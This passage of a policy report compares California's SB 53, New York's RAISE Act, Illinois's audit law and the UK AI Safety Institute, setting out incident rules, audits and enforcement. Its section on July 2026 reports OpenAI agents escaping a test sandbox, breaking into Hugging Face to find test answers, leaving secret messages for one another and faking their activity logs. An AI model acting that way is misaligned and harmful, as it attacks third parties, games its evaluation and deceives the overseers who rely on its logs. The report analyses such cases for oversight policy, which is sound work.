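Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a newer group that lobbies for laws against severe AI risks, replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel during the fight over SB 1047, became Encode's general counsel.

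The companies' positions changed more. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only qualified approval, but it supported SB 53 and sent a representative to the committee hearing in September 2025. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* recorded that OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill and preferred a national policy. No developer spoke against it at the hearing. When the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener said he could not speak for them.

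CalMatters' transcript of that hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows the sponsors dividing the work much as they had in 2024. Adam Billen of Encode argued that companies had already promised basic testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke only about CalCompute and the concentration of computing power. She said Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips that large models need, while Microsoft had 1.8 million.

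### What the signed law requires

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for overlooking smaller models, but he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test.

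The law addresses "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

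A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, the law's term for a safety framework, and comply with it. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. It must also address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The company describes its own approach to each topic, and the law sets no minimum standard. The company can change the framework at any time but must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

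Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day they release it. Small developers need only state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Normally every three months, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models.

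All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or injury results.
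- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the emergency office must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised summary. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted on a forum popular in the AI safety community, said the law had suddenly made the office an important governing body for frontier AI. That is true of the information the office receives, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company or demand more documents.

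The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report every month. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

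Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from large developers, for up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under it. The law also kept CalCompute, though only as a plan. If the state provides the money, a 14-member consortium, with three members from labour organisations, will design the computing cluster and report by January 2027.

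### A duty to tell, without a duty to prevent

The table sets the signed law beside SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it. The last column classifies what remains in SB 53.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Take reasonable care to prevent it; do not release a model at unreasonable risk | No such duty | – |
| Shutdown | Be able to do it | No mention | – |
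| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Mixed |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | – |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Institutional |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees who handle serious risks | Institutional |
| State body | Board with power over thresholds and auditors | Emergency office that receives reports | Institutional |
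| CalCompute | Public computing cluster | Plan for one, if funded | Institutional |

SB 53 retains no purely technical measures, and every provision requires a developer to disclose information or let people speak. The safety community's celebration of the law suggests that it wanted institutions for more than imposing tests and shutdown switches.

Most of what companies have to disclose is technical, and they choose the content. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited an index by the Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 allows a company to do that if it explains the change publicly, and no state official can reject the new threshold as too high.

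SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic asked for in its July 2024 letter. Anthropic's proposal also relied on liability after a catastrophe, though, whereas SB 53 leaves injured people to rely on ordinary negligence law. SB 53 is stricter than the final SB 1047 in one respect, because the Attorney General can penalise a company for breaking its own framework even if no harm follows.

### The September cuts

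The bill took its final shape in early September 2025, when Wiener accepted so many amendments on the Assembly floor that it had to return to the privacy committee. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed how the bill had narrowed since July to meet opponents' concerns. Among the changes were these:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
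- Some kinds of incident counted only if they caused actual harm.
- Assessments of risks from internal use became confidential, where companies would previously have published them.
- The outside audits due from 2030 disappeared.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust which developers the law covered, and the Department of Technology gained a duty to make recommendations.

At least one change since July went the other way, lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

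Jason Winshell, a local journalist, made the fullest case against the final law. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that its backers had traded away safety and liability provisions. Three months later, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) argued that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for whistleblower protections and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

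Comparing the July bill with the signed law supports the complaint about whistleblowers. The bill protected any employee of a large developer, whereas the law protects only those with responsibility for serious risks. California's general whistleblower law limits the loss, because it still covers other employees who report a violation, including a company's breach of its own framework. But an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no rule has much weaker protection, and a warning would be most useful in that situation.

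The lower penalty also matters. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. A single fine would have little financial effect, though it might embarrass a company, and fines for repeated violations would add up.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) focused on the law's lack of audits. ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Newsom presented the same law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*.

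At the September hearing, Billen defended the amendments as the product of negotiation with the governor's staff and others. He said they met good-faith concerns, added duties for smaller developers and brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. The last claim is hard to accept for the removal of audits, because the committee had added them to carry out the group's advice on third-party assessment. Without them, the law relied much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Wiener called the bill "light touch" but impactful, and in February 2026 he was still recommending it as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

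The cuts are weak evidence of what the sponsors valued least. Newsom had vetoed one bill and could veto another, and his administration took part in the negotiations. These cuts may have been the only package of concessions he would have signed. Still, the audits came from a legislative committee in both years, and the sponsors defended the bill without them, which suggests that audits mattered less to them than other provisions. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8.

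### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The first serious case under the incident rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters off. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They then identified Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the test's answers and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

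Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly briefing for legislators. The company stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its test records and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed incidents.

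California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Two of the law's four categories of incident clearly did not apply. Nobody suggested that the agents had stolen a frontier model's weights and injured someone, and the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

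The category for loss of control comes closer to covering the event. OpenAI's representative at the hearing would not say whether the company accepted that label, but models that escape a sandbox and attack another company are outside their developer's control in any ordinary sense. The event still fell outside the category, which covers only loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", because the breach of the other company's servers hurt nobody physically.

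The remaining category is deception. The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in this category and covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. In late August, the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

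Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, but whether it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" is debatable. An official could reasonably conclude that it did, since the law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe. Another could object that stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than causing $1 billion of damage. Snow testified before METR's findings came out, so he may not have had the best evidence for this category. The legislators' briefing left out this category and described reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage.

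Under either of two clauses in the July 2025 text of SB 53, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident, but both clauses had changed by the text of 5 September. The first covered loss of control that caused death, injury "or damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. The agents had commandeered outside computing resources and forced Hugging Face to repel an intrusion, which a lawyer could easily present as damage of that kind. The second clause covered deception, whether or not it increased catastrophic risk.

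Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill gave several grounds for reporting. He was running for Congress on his AI record and had reason to say so, but the bill's text supports him fairly well. Its reportable events included a critical failure of controls and autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested, and neither required an injury. The July 2025 version of his SB 53 would probably have covered the incident too. He had told KQED earlier in the summer that he still considered the signed law strong, though unfinished.

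The public would not have learned of the attack sooner if SB 53 had required a report. OpenAI disclosed the attack eight days after it ended, the law allows 15 days from discovery, and the state would have kept the report confidential. The gap in the law's coverage matters more when a company does not disclose an incident. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

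The investigation also shows what California gave up by dropping the audits. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and OpenAI set the terms. They studied 18 days, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Calvin praised the report but complained that it did not cover OpenAI's "organizational failures". The audits in the July 2025 bill would not have begun until 2030, too late to help in this case. But an auditor with a legal mandate would have had less need to negotiate over what to examine.

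The removal of protections for contractors is also relevant to these incidents. Anthropic's models reached the internet during tests run by an outside firm, which had left a connection open by mistake. The July 2025 version of the bill would have barred developers from using contracts to keep such firms from disclosing information to the Attorney General. The signed law has no such rule and protects only employees.

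### Enforcement and the people who carry it out

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The law's incident rules already cover unreleased models, and the reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The obstacle to applying the rules in July was their high threshold of harm.

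OpenAI's proposal would lower it, but only for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description almost exactly. The proposal would probably not cover another incident OpenAI disclosed that week, in which a model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, thought the problems went further. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the transcript of the August hearing, she spoke of "gaping holes" in what the state could learn. She said no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Kyla Guru of Anthropic took this partly as a point about computing power and asked whether the 10^26 threshold was still right, because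 less capable models were now doing dangerous things. One of the models in Anthropic's own incidents had not been a frontier model.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 because it had not published risk assessments for its latest models, including for loss of control, as it had committed to do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation fits ARI's prediction that enforcement would depend on outsiders' suspicions. But the group had a legal argument only because SB 53 makes a company's published framework enforceable. Attorney General Rob Bonta has separately announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

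How much the law achieves now depends on decisions that the statute leaves open. *Trust but Verify*, a long guide published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), discusses these decisions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues value SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for the policies they think should follow it. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also describe the approach as empowering government to verify what companies claim. That description is generous, because the law gives officials summaries but no right to inspect.

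Several contributors had changed jobs by the time the guide appeared, according to its author list. Michael Chen had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar, who had helped lead the governor's working group, had joined Anthropic. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins were at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and suggested breaking it into smaller bills, had advised on the guide and then joined OpenAI.

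None of this shows that anyone changed their advice to suit a future employer. Chen's move is even good for the law, since the emergency office needs people who can tell a serious framework from an empty one. But SB 53 lets the companies set their own standards and relies on a small number of experts to do the checking, and those experts move between the state, the companies it regulates and the safety community's funders. An independent audit requirement would have made the state less dependent on these experts, provided that the auditors came from outside their group.

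## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law: an oversight office and outside audits return

New York and Illinois each adopted a measure that California had given up. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, led to a permanent state office for frontier AI, similar to but smaller than the Frontier Model Division that Wiener dropped from SB 1047. Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of the largest developers. The main duties in New York begin on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year later.

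### How New York lost its ban on dangerous releases

Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the RAISE Act. Gounardes introduced the Senate version, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), on 27 March. It borrowed heavily from SB 1047, including its compute threshold, its $100 million cost test and much of its list of reportable incidents. Encode, a sponsor of both California bills, supported it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who warn of catastrophic risks.

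The March bill barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The bill did not create a regulator, but it required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and let the Attorney General read the unredacted report. It also protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who disclosed a serious danger, even if the company had broken no law.

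According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, legislators amended the bill on 3 and 9 June, and the New York State Senate passed it on 12 June. The passed version kept the ban on dangerous releases but not the audits or the whistleblower section. Opponents had singled out the audits. A coalition letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, called them a barrier for new companies. It also warned that developers might need approval before releasing a model, although the bill contained no such requirement.

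The Reason Foundation criticized the ban in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, arguing that it would give the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. The Attorney General would have chosen which cases to bring, but a judge would have decided them. Public officials would still have had the last word on how much risk was acceptable, as they would have under SB 1047.

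Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a replacement text, which the New York State Legislature took up later. The replacement repealed the June version and substituted a text very close to California's SB 53. It dropped the release ban and the duties to install safeguards and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted that the maximum fines fell by 90%, and that Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

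| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, broad definition | 72 hours, broad definition | 72 hours, California's narrower definition |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training computation costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
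| State body | Attorney General | Attorney General and emergency services division | Attorney General and a new office |

The June cuts fit the critics' account of the AI safety community, since legislators removed the whistleblower section but kept the duties to test models and install safeguards. The December changes removed those technical duties and added a regulator. Neither round is much evidence of what safety advocates wanted, because legislators made the June cuts and the governor insisted on the December changes. The bill that Encode originally supported did not include the regulator, the most institutional part of the law.

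The sponsors still presented the result as a victory, won despite millions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) was also pleased, because the final version largely matched California's law.

### What New York will require

The law has the same thresholds as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It also imposes the same duties on safety frameworks, reports on new models and summaries of internal risks. As under SB 53, companies choose their own danger thresholds and safeguards.

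New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where SB 53 allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay a report by prolonging its investigation. But New York copied California's four categories of incident. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face again, New York officials would face the same argument over whether anyone had to tell them. The attack would have fitted the June version's definition much better. That version covered a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm.

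Large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the cost of oversight. The final law has no similar ban on models that are dangerous. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. The state can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false.

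The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. The June version expressly allowed injunctions. The final text doesn't mention them, but the Attorney General has a general power to seek court orders against businesses that persistently break the law. New York's ordinary employment law already protects workers who report a specific danger to public safety, so the loss of the whistleblower section also matters less.

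### An office of compliance officers

The new regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT will receive the incident reports and publish a yearly summary that recommends changes to the law. It can write rules to carry out the act and may demand more information than the act lists, such as what happened after an incident. California's emergency office has no comparable power.

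Marc Gilman, DIGIT's first full-time employee, became deputy director in September 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes him as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University and formerly led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. He joined staff from the financial department who already worked on technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI, according to WRFA-LP's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

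The Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, would lead the unit. Like Gilman, she has a legal background, and neither is known for testing models.

A compliance officer and an AI evaluator do different kinds of work. An evaluator tries to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A compliance officer checks who was responsible for that test, whether it took place before release, whether anyone acted on the result and whether the company described it honestly. These checks would be worth making even if the tests turned out to be unreliable. An oversight office can also punish a company for hiding a result, which a laboratory cannot do.

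Compliance staff may, however, accept a weak framework because the company has documented it well. Someone who has never tested a model may not notice that a danger threshold is too high or that a test is too easy to reveal anything. New York is addressing this with a new research centre at Binghamton University. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reported that more than 80 scientists will take part, and News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) added that they will use computing power from Empire AI, a state research programme.

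Shanklin (2026) presented the centre in *New York will independently test AI models* as a way to check companies' work instead of taking their word for it. That will be easier for models on sale to the public. The RAISE Act gives neither DIGIT nor the centre a right to test an unreleased model or enter a developer's offices, and the Hugging Face attack mostly involved an unreleased model. Bank examiners in the same department can inspect a bank's records. DIGIT has taken on the department's staff and working practices but not that power, and the lack of it probably limits DIGIT more than any shortage of AI expertise.

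A financial regulator also has useful connections to other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential AI reports to other states. The department already handles urgent reports, since its cybersecurity rules give banks 72 hours to disclose certain incidents.

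### A second RAISE Act

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed a much stronger law. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported that it would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models, whether or not they had released a product. These companies would have to report quarterly on how far AI was automating their research. State-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power they used for training or automated research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

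Ben Snyder, Encode's director of state policy, welcomed the bill. He told StateScoop that the examiners needed the same technical background as company researchers, so that companies could not "run circles around them". He also defended the limits on computing power, saying companies might develop models too quickly for safety measures to keep up.

Snyder's position is relevant to Selbst and colleagues' complaint about people who never ask whether to build a technology. Encode now supports letting a public official tell a company to train less, or more slowly, which goes further than the training clause that California legislators removed from SB 1047. Supporting a strong bill when it is introduced is easier than defending it in bargaining, and this bill has not yet reached bargaining. But Encode could have pursued better tests without endorsing a limit on training.

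### The Illinois audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identified the yearly outside audit as the law's main advance on those of California and New York. Most of its other provisions resemble those laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, covers the same kinds of incident, and has a 72-hour reporting deadline and New York's scale of fines. It also protects employees who work on serious risks, much as SB 53 does.

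The Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, argued for outside checks of this kind. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, said that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to anintent's blog post *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*, which repeats the quote from another website. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that OpenAI, a former opponent of SB 53, had endorsed the emerging set of state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

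From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor each year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, though few exist for frontier AI.

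The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions, though the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for the report itself, the company can still black out trade secrets and security details. In Illinois, the auditor may therefore be the only outsider who reads everything, whereas New York's March 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General do so.

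### What an auditor could conclude

The auditor mainly has to state whether the company has "substantially complied" with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks, public reports on models and honest statements about risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* therefore calls these compliance audits. Each company writes its own framework, so the value of an audit depends heavily on what the company has promised.

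Suppose a company's framework commits it to test, before every release, whether a model helps beginners make a biological weapon. A named executive must review the results, and a score above a set threshold triggers extra safeguards. An auditor reading the records could find that the company released the model before the tests had finished, that the executive never saw the results, or that the safeguards covered only some versions of the product. The auditor would report these as deviations, and the Attorney General could seek to fine the company for breaking its own framework. The auditor might also find that the company had described a worrying result as reassuring, which the act separately forbids.

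If the company set the figure far too high, a dangerous model could score below it, and the auditor would still have to report that the company had complied. If the company promised only to "consider" safeguards, almost any decision would comply. As under SB 53, the company could also weaken its framework between audits if it explained the change publicly. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so the audits may encourage companies to promise less.

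The act lets auditors go somewhat further. A framework must address ten topics, and an auditor could fault a company that left one out. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety had no power to delay a release. No capability evaluation would reveal that, and the finding would be useful even if the company's tests were poor.

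Under a federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed reviewers would go beyond checking compliance and assess whether a very large developer's framework was adequate. They would need some basis for calling a framework inadequate, and Anthropic's 2024 objection that nobody yet knew what a good protocol looked like would apply to them too. Illinois avoided that problem by letting companies set the standard.

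### The attempts to override state laws

Congress could override all of these state laws, a step known as federal pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December, which Alston & Bird pointed out was eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to strike the laws down.

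Encode, ARI and the Future of Life Institute campaigned against pre-emption. Forty state attorneys general, many Republican governors and children's safety groups also objected to the 2025 ban, so the safety community cannot claim most of the credit for the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against it. But by joining the campaign, it defended the power of states to regulate AI, including in areas such as child safety that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

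The dispute spread to elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments that favours a single national policy. Bores, the RAISE Act's author, was running for Congress, and in November the fund named him its first target because of the bill. This was probably also a warning to other state legislators. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and an allied fund paid for advertisements backing Bores. The election was therefore partly a contest between AI companies and their investors, and the safety community's candidate depended on some of that same industry for help.

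The case for one federal rule is serious. Companies sell the same model in every state, and a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. The federal government has classified knowledge about weapons that a New York state office lacks. Voters elsewhere have no say over New York's rules, even though a developer will probably apply the strictest state's requirements across the country. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy, and that conflicting laws would weaken the United States in its competition with other countries.

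The complaint about conflicting laws is weaker for frontier AI than for most other uses of the technology. The three state laws have nearly identical definitions and duties, so a company can comply with all of them by using one framework, meeting the shortest reporting deadline and undergoing the Illinois audit. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, called compulsory transparency the right starting point. The Illinois act also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, if that law includes comparable audits. The arguments about expertise and democratic authority are harder to answer, but they support passing a federal law, not removing the state laws before Congress has replaced them.

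By late 2026, federal proposals had moved closer to the states' approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' June draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), included licensed outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in Congress in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, a power that none of the three states has. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a year before Illinois will require them to.

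## The UK AI Safety Institute: a public body built around testing

The AI Safety Institute is a research body inside the British government that tests advanced AI models, often before companies release them. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023, and a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Neither government gave it legal power over AI companies. It fits the critics' account better than the American state laws do, because its main work is technical. But several AI safety researchers gave up other jobs to join it, and one researcher's stated reasons for doing so complicate that account.

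### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His government created a £100 million taskforce chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth.

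When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to work there. In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up inside government. It argued that a neutral third party should develop the tests, because AI companies would otherwise be assessing their own systems. The taskforce still followed the ordinary rules of a department. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the science secretary, ministers answered to Parliament, and appointees had to follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

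In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Hogarth (2024) recorded in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed that AI "poses significant risks". Nine companies had also agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. The government then turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, extending its term and broadening its mission.

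The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, who later helped to draft the EU code of practice, to chair the writing group, and the institute supplied the secretariat. The organisers deliberately limited the report to summarising existing research, without recommending policies. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN discussed it at the first meeting of its advisory panel in early 2024. The report gave many governments a shared account of the evidence, which no capability evaluation could do.

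The institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced AI, supporting safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The paper ruled out regulating, declaring any system safe, and taking responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

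### Who joined, and what the institute counted

The taskforce and the institute recruited mainly from AI safety research, universities and the British state. The table lists some of the senior people. Its last column is an editorial judgement based on their public work.

| Person | Role | Background | Known tie to the AI safety community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Deep learning pioneer who warns of catastrophic risk | Yes |
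| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Yes |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research until early 2024 | Led a Cambridge group on deep learning and alignment | Yes |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, later chief scientist | Led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, later vice-chair | Led OpenAI's governance team | Yes |
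| Yarin Gal | Research director | Oxford machine learning researcher | None known |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director for societal impacts | Oxford cognitive neuroscientist | None known |
| Ollie Ilott | Director of the taskforce | Civil servant from Downing Street | None known |
| Anne Keast-Butler, Matt Collins, Alex van Someren | Advisory board | National security officials | None known |
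| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, an intelligence agency | None known |

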